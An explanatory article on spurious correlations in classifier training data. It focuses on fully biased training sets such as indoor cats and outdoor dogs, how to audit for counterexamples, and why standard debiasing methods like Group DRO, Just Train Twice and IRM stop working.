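# Debiasing when every training example carries the same bias

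## What a fully biased training set is

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories using a rule learned from examples. Its makers gather pictures labelled with the right answers, called the training set, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model, usually a neural network, until the model's answers match the labels. The procedure measures only this match, so if some incidental property of the pictures goes along with the right answer, the model can learn to rely on that property. It will then fail on pictures where the property no longer goes along with the right answer. Debiasing is the general name for attempts to prevent this. Most debiasing methods need at least a few training examples in which the property and the right answer don't go together, and a fully biased training set contains no such examples.

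In their survey *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) use "spurious correlation" to mean a link between a label and an inessential feature of the input. They note that other researchers write about the same problem as shortcut learning or group robustness.

### Cats indoors, dogs outdoors

Suppose someone wants a classifier that tells cats from dogs and collects 500 photographs of cats, all indoors, and 500 of dogs, all outdoors. A network could learn many rules from these photographs, including one that uses the shape of the animal and one that labels every indoor picture "cat" and every outdoor picture "dog". Both rules get all 1,000 photographs right. Holding back 200 of them as a test would not show which rule the network had learned, because the held-back cats are indoors too. The two rules disagree on a photograph of a cat in a garden, which the shape rule labels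 a cat and the background rule labels a dog.

Shape is the intended feature, the property that the makers want the model to use. The background is the bias attribute, an unintended cue that goes with the label in training but need not do so later. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "bias attribute" and defines the remaining terms by reference to the unintended rule. An example is bias-aligned if that rule gets it right, and bias-conflicting, or more simply a counterexample, if the rule gets it wrong. A photograph is therefore a counterexample only to a particular rule. A photograph of a cat in a garden is a counterexample to "indoors means cat", but if the owner took it with the same camera as all the other cat pictures, it is not a counterexample to a rule based on the camera.

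Each combination of label and bias attribute makes up a group. Two animals and two backgrounds give four groups:

| Group | Photographs in training | Shape rule | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | 500 | right | right |
| Dog outdoors | 500 | right | right |
| Cat outdoors | 0 | right | wrong |
| Dog indoors | 0 | right | wrong |

Average accuracy can hide a failure in a small group, so the standard measure in this field is worst-group accuracy:

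worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all groups g, of (correct answers in g ÷ examples in g)

On a test set with equal numbers in all four groups, the background rule has an average accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. On the 1,000 training photographs, accuracy is undefined for the groups in the two lower rows because they contain no photographs. Worst-group accuracy computed over only the groups that are present is 100% for both rules.

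### The loss that training minimises

The network's raw output is called the logit. In this example, a positive logit means cat, a negative one means dog, and a logit further from zero means a more confident prediction. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)) converts the logit into the probability of "cat", so a logit of 4 becomes about 98%. The margin is m = y × logit, where y is the true label, +1 for cat and −1 for dog. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a larger positive margin means the network is more confident in that correct prediction.

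Training needs a penalty for wrong or hesitant answers, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. With two classes it takes the form of the logistic loss:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

A margin of 4 costs 0.018, a margin of 0 costs 0.693 and a margin of −4 costs 4.018. The loss keeps shrinking as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Ordinary training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the model with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

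average loss = (1/n) × [log(1 + e^(−m₁)) + … + log(1 + e^(−mₙ))]

One counterexample in a hundred is enough to give a network that classifies by shape a clearly lower loss than one that classifies by background. If both networks give logits of +4 or −4, every margin on the original 1,000 photographs is 4, and both networks have an average loss of 0.018. If ten of the indoor cats are then replaced with ten cats in gardens, the shape network's loss stays at 0.018. The background network has a margin of −4 on the ten new photographs, and its average loss more than triples, to 0.058.

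Ordinary training may not make good use of that difference, because a large network can keep the background rule and memorise the ten exceptions. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports a gap of the kind that memorising would produce. It introduced Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted on to land or water backgrounds, with 4,795 training images and only 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. Under ordinary training, a standard image network classified every training image correctly, but on new images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, a large set of celebrity portraits in which blond hair is correlated with being a woman, the same procedure gave 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

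### A few counterexamples, or none

Waterbirds has become a standard test, and its proportions are typical. In experiments by Nam and colleagues, between 95% and 99.5% of the training examples were bias-aligned. On handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the digit, ordinary training scored 77.6% on a balanced test when 5% of the training digits were counterexamples, and 35.3% when 0.5% were. More recent work stays in the same range. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses a correlation of 0.95 for coloured digits, Waterbirds and CelebA. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) assumes that each class has a majority background, which may also appear in a minority of another class's pictures. The paper points out that two examples with the same background and different labels must then be one bias-aligned example and one counterexample, a pair that does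 not exist among the 1,000 cats and dogs.

In *MetaShift*, Liang and Zou (2022) created a real version of the cat and dog problem. They assembled 1,700 training photographs, with cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, and varied the share of counterexamples. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.5% with 12% counterexamples, 70.1% with 6%, and 56.2% with 1% (17 photographs). These figures may be slightly high because the software Liang and Zou used automatically draws minority examples more often than their share. The experiment stopped at 1%, and *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), which uses a later version of the benchmark, still describes the cats as only predominantly indoors.

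A training set with no counterexamples to the bias poses a different kind of problem from one with a few. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) calls the first case a complete spurious correlation and the second, more usual case an incomplete one. In the complete case, the intended feature and the bias attribute have a correlation of exactly 1 in the training data and less than 1 in the target data, which comes from the setting where the model will be used. The second condition matters because a rule that identifies cats by their indoor background does no harm if every cat the model meets is indoors. The first condition is strict. If the training set has only indoor cats and outdoor dogs, adding ten pictures of dogs on sofas makes the correlation incomplete, even with no outdoor cats, because the background rule now makes ten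 mistakes.

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, express the same condition as H(Y|A) = 0, which means that knowing the attribute A leaves no uncertainty about the label Y. To study it, they deleted every counterexample from the CelebA training set, leaving only blond women and men who were not blond. This cut the set from 162,770 portraits to 89,754. A network trained on it in the ordinary way scored 66.1% on a balanced test, but only 33.9% on the counterexamples in that test, well below chance. Because that score was above zero, sex cannot have been the only thing the network learned to use.

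The common way to produce such a set on purpose is to delete the counterexamples, and this works for text as well. From a set of restaurant reviews, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) keeps for training only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that do not. This leaves 4,038 training examples and 4,279 counterexamples for testing.

### Several rules, one score

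When several different rules fit the training data equally well, the problem is underspecified. A set of equations with more unknowns than equations can be underspecified in the same way, because many solutions satisfy it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) apply the word to a training procedure that could return many models with equally strong results on held-out data. They changed only arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting values, in systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. The resulting models scored similarly on ordinary tests but differently on stress tests, which are sets of inputs built to probe one particular behaviour.

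In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe a toy experiment that is closer to the cats and dogs example. Their images showed stars, always at the top right or bottom left, and moons, always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: shape, position, and a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A small network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. The researchers write that the difference between the intended rule and the shortcut is "not something a neural network can possibly infer from the training data". They add that a convolutional network, which treats all parts of an image alike, could not have taken this shortcut. The training images would have been the same, so the different outcome would have come from an assumption built into the model.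 Without an assumption that rules out the shortcut, networks tend to settle on the simplest cue that works, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a related failure, in which the unintended cue carries information that the intended feature lacks. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink around lesions that doctors had already judged suspicious. The ink reflected a doctor's opinion, possibly based on things the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate model for that data had to use it. Cats and dogs are a simpler case because shape alone is enough to tell them apart. Real datasets can have both problems at once.

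### Two cases from medical imaging

In 2020 many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs. Images of infected patients were scarce, so researchers often took them from one source and the healthy comparison images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a training set of this type. All 112,120 negative images came from a single hospital in the United States, and all 408 positive ones came from a public repository of figures from scientific publications and images from websites. The source therefore determined the label of every image, and a network could predict the label from any systematic difference between the two sources.

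Networks trained on this set did well on held-out images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from other hospitals. To find out what the networks were using, the researchers took a positive and a negative radiograph and swapped the small letters that mark left and right. This raised the negative image's logit by 13.85, far more than swapping random patches of the same size typically did. The height of the patient's shoulders in the frame also affected the networks' predictions.

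Even here "fully biased" needs a qualification, and DeGrave and colleagues call the confounding "near worst-case". A network can detect an image's repository only through features such as letters, arrows, borders and posture. The paper shows that these differ consistently between repositories, but not that any one of them separates the classes perfectly. The networks also seem to have learned some real signs of disease, though DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of the performance to them. As with the ink marks, the intended feature may also be an imperfect guide to the label. An infected patient's lungs can look normal, and if some of the 408 did, classifying by source fitted the labels better than classifying by signs of disease.

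Other collections were better, but not reliably. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found give-away differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely used public set, but not in three sets curated by medical professionals. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that some earlier work used children for one class and adults for the other. Even with that difference removed and the images cropped to the lungs, the paper's networks could still exploit cues specific to the source.

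The confounding was much weaker in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* (Zhao, Adeli and Pohl, 2020), although Li and colleagues cite the diagnosis of HIV from brain scans as an example of strong bias. The task was to distinguish 122 patients with HIV from 223 healthy controls, and the bias attribute was age, which changes the brain in ways visible on a scan. The patients were older by about six years on average (51 years with a standard deviation of 8.3, against 45 with a standard deviation of 17), and the two age ranges overlapped widely. Zhao and colleagues could pick out 122 controls with practically the same age distribution as the patients, so the training set held plenty of counterexamples.

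Partial confounding still biased a standard network. Within the age-matched group, the network recognised 65.7% of the older patients but only 36.3% of the younger ones, most of whom it labelled healthy. The matched group made this failure measurable. A similar subset cannot be drawn from the radiographs, because that collection has no sick and healthy patients from the same source.

### What a remedy has to achieve

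A remedy for the fully biased case must first get the model to learn the intended feature, which may not happen when the background alone already brings the loss close to zero. The model must then rely on that feature when the two cues disagree. The cues agree in every training photograph, so this preference has to come from outside the labels, either from the design of the network and its loss or from a person who knows what the label is supposed to mean. Daniels and colleagues take the second route at the end of their procedure, where they use a small number of labels from the target data to choose one of several candidate models. Finally, showing that the remedy worked requires photographs of cats outdoors and dogs indoors, because a model can score perfectly on the original collection using either cue.

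## Checking whether the training set has any counterexamples

A training set is fully biased with respect to a particular cue, so the check has to start with a cue. Suppose the set contains photographs and the suspected cue is the background. If the makers recorded the background of every photograph, they can count the counterexamples. If they didn't, they can inspect a sample, though finding no counterexamples there doesn't prove that the rest of the set has none. Sometimes nobody knows which cue to suspect, and someone has to propose candidates first.

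### Counting the groups

With the backgrounds on record, the makers tabulate background against label and look for empty cells. The conditional entropy H(Y|A) turns that table into one number, the average uncertainty about the label Y that remains for someone who knows the attribute A:

H(Y|A) = −Σₐ p(a) × Σᵧ p(y|a) × log₂ p(y|a)

Here p(a) is the share of examples with attribute value a, p(y|a) is the share of those examples that have label y, and terms with p(y|a) = 0 count as zero. Li and colleagues use H(Y|A) to measure the strength of a bias, where a lower value means a stronger bias.

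With 500 cats indoors and 500 dogs outdoors, every p(y|a) is 0 or 1, so H(Y|A) is 0 bits. Suppose instead that the 1,000 photographs include five counterexamples, three cats outdoors and two dogs indoors:

| Background | Cats | Dogs | Uncertainty about the label (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 497 | 2 | 0.0377 |
| Outdoors | 3 | 498 | 0.0528 |

Weighting the rows by their size gives 0.499 × 0.0377 + 0.501 × 0.0528, or about 0.045 bits. A single cat outdoors would give 0.010 bits, and a background unrelated to the animal would give 1 bit. Li and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures are in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats). Their value for the original CelebA training set is 0.36 nats, or 0.52 bits.

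A low H(Y|A) can be misleading. A set of 995 cats and 5 dogs has an H(Y|A) of 0.045 bits even if the background is irrelevant, because nearly every picture shows a cat. Comparing H(Y|A) with H(Y), the uncertainty about the label when the attribute is unknown, helps detect this. An attribute with a different value for every photograph, such as the file name, always gives 0 bits, but a network can't use it on new pictures.

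Wrong labels can make a training set seem to have counterexamples when it has none. If someone labels a dog in a garden "cat", the photograph is counted with real cats in gardens, but a rule based on the animal's shape fails to predict that label, just as the background rule does. Before trusting a small count of counterexamples, the makers should look at the photographs included in it.

### Checking a sample

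Without a record of the backgrounds, the makers can draw photographs at random and inspect them. If a share p of the training set are counterexamples, the chance that n random draws miss them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding none:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 randomly chosen examples include no counterexamples, we can be 95% confident that counterexamples make up no more than 1% of the training set. In a set of 100,000 photographs, that still allows about 1,000 counterexamples. The smallest share in the experiments by Nam and colleagues was 0.5%, and ruling out a share that large takes about 600 checks without finding a counterexample. Ruling out even one counterexample among 100,000 photographs with the same confidence would require inspecting 95,000 of them.

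Reviewers should sample each class separately. If only 1% of the photographs show dogs, 300 random draws will include about three dog photographs, too few to learn much about dogs indoors. A small class is easy to inspect completely. For example, the radiograph collection that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt had only 408 positive images.

A targeted search can find a counterexample faster than checking random examples. Nam and colleagues train one network to be as biased as possible, using a loss that favours examples it already fits well. On coloured digits, this network classified all the bias-aligned examples correctly but was close to chance on the counterexamples, so its mistakes are a good place to look. One confirmed counterexample proves that not every training example carries the bias. Finding none this way doesn't give the 3/n bound, which holds only for random draws.

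### Why a handful matters

Many debiasing methods work by giving counterexamples more weight. Such a method can count each of five counterexamples a hundred times, but it has nothing to reweight if the training set contains none. Nam and colleagues say that their method assumes some exist. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) varied the share of counterexamples in a set of paired images. When there were none, ordinary training and two standard remedies did no better than guessing.

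If the makers wrongly conclude from the audit that there are no counterexamples, they may collect new data when a cheaper method would have worked. If they wrongly assume that there are some, a method that looks for hard examples will instead give extra weight to blurred or mislabelled pictures. When a sample of 300 from a large set contains no counterexamples, it is reasonable to try a method that needs them, but not to rely on it without testing it on known counterexamples.

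### When nobody knows the cue

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for unknown cues in text. Their main test used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The procedure has three main steps:

1. A large language model reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code, for instance one that checks whether the second sentence contains "no", "not" or "never".
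2. The program runs the code on 5,000 examples and tests whether each pattern occurs with some label more often than chance would explain. It looks for associations in one part of the data and repeats the test on the rest.
3. The language model rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears but the right answer stays the same, and a second language model checks the result. The program then measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

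The third step is needed because a classifier may not use every pattern in the data. On MultiNLI, the language model proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172, and the program selected ten of these after the statistical tests. Removing negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 percentage points on average. Ravuru and Srivastava had trained BERT, an older language model, on the task. It relied on nine of the ten patterns, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six.

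The pattern with the strongest association failed the third step on both models, but it had only 27 usable rewrites, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The rewrites were mostly sound, as a human reviewer found that 94 out of 100 kept their label.

Two parts of UNMASK cause problems when the bias is complete. Before rewriting anything, the program screens each pattern using counterexamples, which are examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. A fully biased set has none. An optional filter also discards any pattern that occurs in more than 90% of a class, on the assumption that it is probably part of the class's definition. An indoor background occurs in 100% of the cat photographs, so the filter would discard it even though it is the source of the bias. Someone who suspects a complete bias would have to switch off the filter, skip the screening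 and go straight to the rewriting, which creates the missing counterexamples.

Even then, a person has to say which cue is unintended, because the animal's shape passes every test that the background passes. The method also covers only patterns in text that can be written as a line of code. DeGrave and colleagues ran the same kind of test on images by swapping the side markers in radiographs, but the researchers themselves had to think of testing the markers.

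A pattern can also have no exceptions but appear in too few examples to make the training set fully biased. In SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, phrases such as "not enough" and "too much" always had a negative label, but they occurred in only 0.8% of the negative sentences.

### Accuracy and training errors are no guide

High accuracy on held-out data can't replace these checks. When two models disagree on an example in a two-class task, one of them must be wrong, so two models with error rates of at most ε disagree on at most 2ε of the examples. If a shape network and a background network both score 99.5% on held-out photographs, they give the same answer on at least 99% of them. The more accurate both networks are, the less the held-out photographs can distinguish them. Lee and colleagues make this argument for any set of near-perfect models. In *Evading the Simplicity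 Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) conclude that choosing a model for a new setting requires information from outside the original distribution, such as a small validation set.

If a network makes no training errors, the training set may contain no counterexamples, or the network may have memorised them, as Sagawa and colleagues' network apparently did on Waterbirds. Training errors don't prove that counterexamples exist, since they can come from bad labels or unclear pictures. A model can also make few errors on a training set with many counterexamples. On CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of religion or race are correlated with the label "toxic", BERT's error rate was about 3%. This gave too few mistakes for a method that gives them more weight to work, so Ravuru and Srivastava left that method out.

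### Benchmarks of each kind

Papers on debiasing often report results from both training sets with counterexamples and training sets without them, and you can't always tell which is which from the benchmark's name. "Colored MNIST", for example, is a family of datasets made by colouring MNIST's handwritten digits. Nam and colleagues' version has 0.5% to 5% counterexamples. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) uses a version with none, in which every 0 is red and every 1 is green.

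| Training set | Label | Bias attribute | Counterexamples in training | Conditional entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST/CIFAR pairs | car or truck | digit 0 or 1 | none | 0 |
| Four-block collages | one of two classes | any block except the intended one | none | 0 |
| CelebA with counterexamples removed, or CelebA-CC | blond or not | sex | none | 0 |
| Waterbirds-CC | waterbird or landbird | water or land | none | 0 |
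| MultiNLI-CC, two-class version | contradiction or not | negation words | none | 0 |
| Biased Action Recognition (BAR), original | six actions | place | none, by construction | 0 |
| BAR, later versions | six actions | place | 1% or 5% | above 0 |
| Colored MNIST, 90% and 80% correlation | digit 0–4 or 5–9 | red or green | 10% and 20% | 0.47 and 0.72 |
| CelebA, standard | blond or not | sex | 1,387 blond men; 71,629 women who aren't blond | 0.52 |
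| Prostate "cutout" set | cancerous or benign | small squares missing from the image | 2,500 cancerous with squares; 75,000 benign without | 0.91 |

An MNIST/CIFAR pair joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always pairs a 0 with a car, and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck. Teney and colleagues extended the idea to collages of four blocks, adding pictures of clothing and house numbers. Each block alone predicts the label, and none is designated in advance as the correct one. The four test sets each randomise all but one block, so a model's score on a set shows whether it has learned to use the remaining block.

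"CC" stands for complete correlation. Lee and colleagues made these versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI by keeping only the majority groups. Li and colleagues made the same deletion in CelebA, which left them with 89,754 portraits. The cut to MultiNLI was drastic because, in Ravuru and Srivastava's sample of the original, only 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the second sentence were contradictions, and only 32% of contradictions had such a word. The two-class version that Daniels and colleagues use keeps only contradictions with a negation word and other pairs without one. For all the CC sets, "none" refers to the labelled examples. The methods that Lee and colleagues and Daniels and colleagues propose also use unlabelled target data, which do contain the missing combinations.

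Nam and colleagues built BAR from photographs of people, using six typical pairs of action and place: climbing on a rock wall, diving underwater, fishing on the water's surface, racing on a paved track, throwing on a playing field and vaulting against the sky. They put pictures that matched one of the pairs in the training set and the others in the test set. Tiwari and Shenoy therefore list its share of counterexamples as 0%. That figure follows from the sorting rule, so a few counterexamples could have slipped through. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) lists 1,941 training images, few enough for one person to check them all. Later work has changed the set, and *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) reports results for versions with 1% and 5% counterexamples, so a result on "BAR" is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

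Tiwari and Shenoy also give 0% for NICO, a set of animals photographed in different contexts. As they describe it, each of the ten animals appears in seven of the ten contexts during training. The animals must therefore share contexts, so the context can't determine the label. The 0% means only that the training set lacks the three contexts per animal that the test adds.

The Colored MNIST training set in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) is one of the sets with counterexamples. It combines two sets, one in which colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and another in which it agrees 80% of the time. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that identified every digit correctly would score only 75%. Colour therefore predicts the training labels better than the digit's shape does, and it is also easier to learn.

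For standard CelebA, papers usually quote the 0.85% of portraits that show blond men, which makes the bias look closer to complete than it is. That figure shows only that men in the dataset are almost never blond. If the unintended rule is "women are blond and men are not", then non-blond women are counterexamples too, and the two groups together make up 45% of the training set.

The cutout set is even further from a complete bias. In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) took 200,000 microscope images of prostate tissue, half of them cancerous, and removed 16 small squares from 25% of the benign images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones. Images with missing squares are therefore usually benign, but most images have none missing. A network that used only the squares would be right on about 61% of the training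 images, and to do better it would have to learn something about the tissue.

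## Why standard debiasing methods stop working

Most debiasing methods change ordinary training to give counterexamples more influence on the model. When there are no counterexamples, the formulas either reduce to ordinary training or give extra influence to the wrong pictures. Two versions of the cats and dogs set show how this happens. The fully biased set has 500 cats indoors and 500 dogs outdoors, and the mixed set replaces ten of the indoor cats with cats in gardens. As before, a shape network and a background network both give logits of +4 or −4, so the loss is 0.018 for a right answer and 4.018 for a wrong one.

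### Weighting the groups

Group reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. In the mixed set, the ten garden cats are 1% of the pictures, but reweighting gives them a third of the total weight because there are three groups. The background network's loss then rises from 0.058 to 1.35, while the shape network's stays at 0.018.

The makers really want a low loss on target data, where all four groups might be equally common. Statisticians can estimate such an average from training data by giving each example this weight:

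weight = (share of the group in the target data) ÷ (share of the group in the training data)

For cats outdoors in the fully biased set, the weight would be 0.25 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and there is no photograph to apply it to. The two groups that are present are the same size, so they get equal weights and the loss is the ordinary average. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* that reweighting is valid only if every group in the test data also occurs in training. Sampling rare groups more often, instead of weighting them, has the same limitation.

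Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest average loss:

minimise over models: max over groups g of L(g), where L(g) = (total loss in g) ÷ (examples in g)

In the mixed set, the worst-group loss is 4.018 for the background network and 0.018 for the shape network. In the fully biased set, two groups are empty, so their loss L(g) is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The maximum therefore covers only the other two groups, and it is 0.018 for both networks.

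Group DRO works well when the training set contains counterexamples to the bias. In results that Tsirigotis and colleagues compiled, it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% with ordinary training to 91.4% on Waterbirds, and from 47.2% to 88.9% on CelebA. It can also help when the training set is small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used 800 training images in most of its tests. In one of these tests, the original network misclassified nearly all the minority-group images, and Group DRO corrected about half of these errors.

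### Looking for the network's mistakes

Group DRO needs to know the background of every training picture. Several methods avoid this by training a network that relies on the bias and treating its mistakes as likely counterexamples. *Just Train Twice* (2021) has two stages:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a few passes through the data, and collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set E.
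2. Train a new network in which each example in E counts λ times:

loss = λ × (total loss on E) + (total loss on the other examples)

If the first network labels the mixed set by background, E consists of the ten garden cats. With λ = 50, they carry as much weight as 500 photographs. In the fully biased set, the same network makes no mistakes, so E is empty and the second stage repeats ordinary training.

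On real photographs, E would probably contain some pictures, but not the ones the method needs. It might contain a blurred or mislabelled picture, and giving a wrong label 50 times the weight encourages the network to memorise it. A picture of a cat in a glass conservatory could end up in E because the room looks like a garden. That picture might push the network slightly towards using shape, but only by luck.

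Just Train Twice also needs a small validation set with group labels to choose λ and other settings. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) instead chose the settings by overall validation accuracy, and the method then outperformed ordinary training only on MNIST among the datasets tested. A validation set taken from a fully biased collection has the same empty groups as the training set, so it is no more useful for choosing them.

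*Learning from Failure*, the method of Nam and colleagues, trains a biased and a debiased network at the same time. The biased one uses a modified loss, called generalised cross-entropy:

GCE = (1 − p^q) ÷ q

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the right label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. An example's gradient determines how strongly it changes the network, and with this loss it is p^q times the usual cross-entropy gradient. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.98 keeps 99% of its usual influence, while one with p = 0.02 keeps only 14%, so training strengthens whatever the network learned first.

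The debiased network uses ordinary cross-entropy, but each example has a weight:

W(x) = CE(biased) ÷ (CE(biased) + CE(debiased))

CE(biased) and CE(debiased) are the two networks' cross-entropy losses on that example. Suppose the biased network uses the background and the debiased one still gives both classes equal probability, so its loss is 0.693 on every picture. A garden cat gets a weight of 4.018 ÷ 4.711, or 0.85, and every other picture gets 0.018 ÷ 0.711, or about 0.026. The ten garden cats now have about a quarter of the total weight. On coloured digits with 0.5% counterexamples, this method raised accuracy on a balanced test from 35.3% to 63.4%.

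In the fully biased set, every picture starts with a weight of 0.026, and the weights approach 0.5 as the debiased network becomes as confident as the biased one. A weight shared by every picture can change the speed of training, but not whether the shape network or the background network has the lower loss.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, use a biased network to decide how often to draw each example. In the exact form of their method, the weight is the probability that the example is a counterexample divided by the share of counterexamples in the training set, which is 0 ÷ 0 in a fully biased set. In practice they use the biased network's probability p for the right label:

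chance of drawing example i = (1 − pᵢ) ÷ (sum of 1 − p over all examples)

These chances always add up to 1, so the method still favours some examples over others when there are no counterexamples. If the biased network gives p = 0.98 to 999 pictures and p = 0.5 to one blurred picture, the method draws the blurred one about 24 times as often as uniform sampling would. Han and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the difference in loss between bias-aligned examples and counterexamples. The limit contains a term proportional to 1 ÷ √n, where n is the size of the smaller group, so it becomes too loose to guarantee anything as n approaches zero.

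Han and colleagues tested their method on the original Biased Action Recognition set, which has only bias-aligned training images. On test images in which action and place disagree, ordinary training scored 63.2% and five debiasing methods scored between 63.5% and 66.1%. Their method scored highest, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points over three runs. On a set of portraits with 0.5% counterexamples, where the label was young or old and the bias attribute was sex, the same method raised accuracy on counterexamples from 55.9% to 76.8%. Data augmentation, which randomly crops, rotates and recolours the pictures, accounted for 13 of those 21 points. It may also explain some of the small gain on the action photographs.

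### Adding the biased model's answer

Product-of-experts training, which some papers call logit adjustment or logit correction, handles the bias differently. During training, the makers add the logarithm of a biased model's probabilities to the main network's outputs and update only the main network. When they later use the main network, they leave the biased model out. The idea is that the main network will learn whatever the biased model can't explain. Tsirigotis and colleagues write the combined prediction as

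p(y | x, a) ∝ exp( h(x)ᵧ + log p̂(y | a) )

where h(x)ᵧ is the main network's output for label y, and p̂(y | a) is the share of training pictures with background a that have label y. With two classes, this adds the biased model's margin b to the main network's margin m:

loss = log(1 + e^(−(m + b)))

size of the gradient with respect to m = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(m + b))

The mixed set has 500 dogs and ten cats outdoors, so b is ln(500 ÷ 10) = 3.9 for the dogs and −3.9 for the outdoor cats. At the start of training m is about 0, so each dog contributes a gradient of 0.02 and each outdoor cat contributes 0.98. Each group's total is 9.8. No dogs are indoors, so p̂(cat | indoors) is 1, b is infinite, and the indoor cats contribute nothing. The whole training signal now comes from outdoor pictures, where the animal varies but the type of background doesn't.

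In the fully biased set, p̂ is 1 for the right label of every picture. The combined model therefore already gives the right label a probability of 1, so the gradient is zero everywhere and the main network keeps its starting values. The main network should learn the ratio p(y | x, a) ÷ p(y | a), but this equals 1 ÷ 1 for every training picture, so a network that gives the same output for all pictures represents it perfectly.

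Some methods take b from a trained network instead of counting, so b is finite. With b = 4, the initial gradient is 0.018 for every picture, about 28 times smaller than in ordinary training. The main network can still learn from this, but nothing directs it towards shape, because the loss is 0.0003 whether the shape network or the background network takes its place.

### Comparing environments

Two other methods, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and risk extrapolation (REx), need training data from several environments, for example photographs from several owners. They look for a rule that works equally well in each. If R(e) is the average loss in environment e, REx adds a penalty on the variance of these losses:

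REx loss = sum of R(e) + β × variance of R(e)

IRM looks for a representation on which the same output layer is the best one in every environment. Its usual practical version multiplies the logits by a number w and penalises any environment whose loss could be lower with a w other than 1:

IRM loss = sum of R(e) + λ × sum of (dR(e)/dw at w = 1)²

The settings β and λ control the strength of the penalties. If 5% of one owner's pictures and 20% of another's are counterexamples, the background network's losses are 0.218 and 0.818, with a variance of 0.09, while the shape network's loss is 0.018 for both owners. REx therefore penalises only the background network.

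If neither owner has counterexamples, both networks have a loss of 0.018 in both environments, so the variance is zero. The derivative in the IRM penalty is −0.072 for both networks and both owners. Each penalty is therefore the same for both networks. The background rule has different error rates in two environments only if at least one of them contains counterexamples.

The REx penalty can even favour the background network over the shape network. If one owner's pictures are blurred, the shape network's margins on them might fall to 2, which raises its loss there to 0.127. The background network does just as well on blurred pictures, so its loss is the same for both owners. REx then penalises only the shape network.

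### One training set for two tasks

These failures have a common cause, which is that the training set doesn't contain the information needed to choose between the two rules. The argument has five steps:

1. One laboratory wants to tell cats from dogs. It collects the 1,000 fully biased photographs and labels every cat +1 and every dog −1.
2. Another laboratory wants to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones. It happens to have the same 1,000 photographs, and it labels indoor scenes +1 and outdoor scenes −1. Its images and labels are identical to the first laboratory's.
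3. A learning procedure that receives only images and labels must return the same model to both laboratories. If the procedure involves random choices, it returns each possible model with the same probability to both.
4. For a cat in a garden, the right answer is +1 for the laboratory studying animals and −1 for the one studying scenes. Any answer is therefore right for one laboratory and wrong for the other, and the same holds for a dog indoors.
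5. The model's accuracies on these pictures for the two tasks add up to 100%. If it scores 90% on the animal task, it scores 10% on the scene task.

Teney and colleagues make the same point with birds photographed against a blue sky. If shape and background are equally predictive, the data can't show whether the label "bird" refers to the bird or to the sky. They conclude that regularisers and network architectures alone can't solve the general problem.

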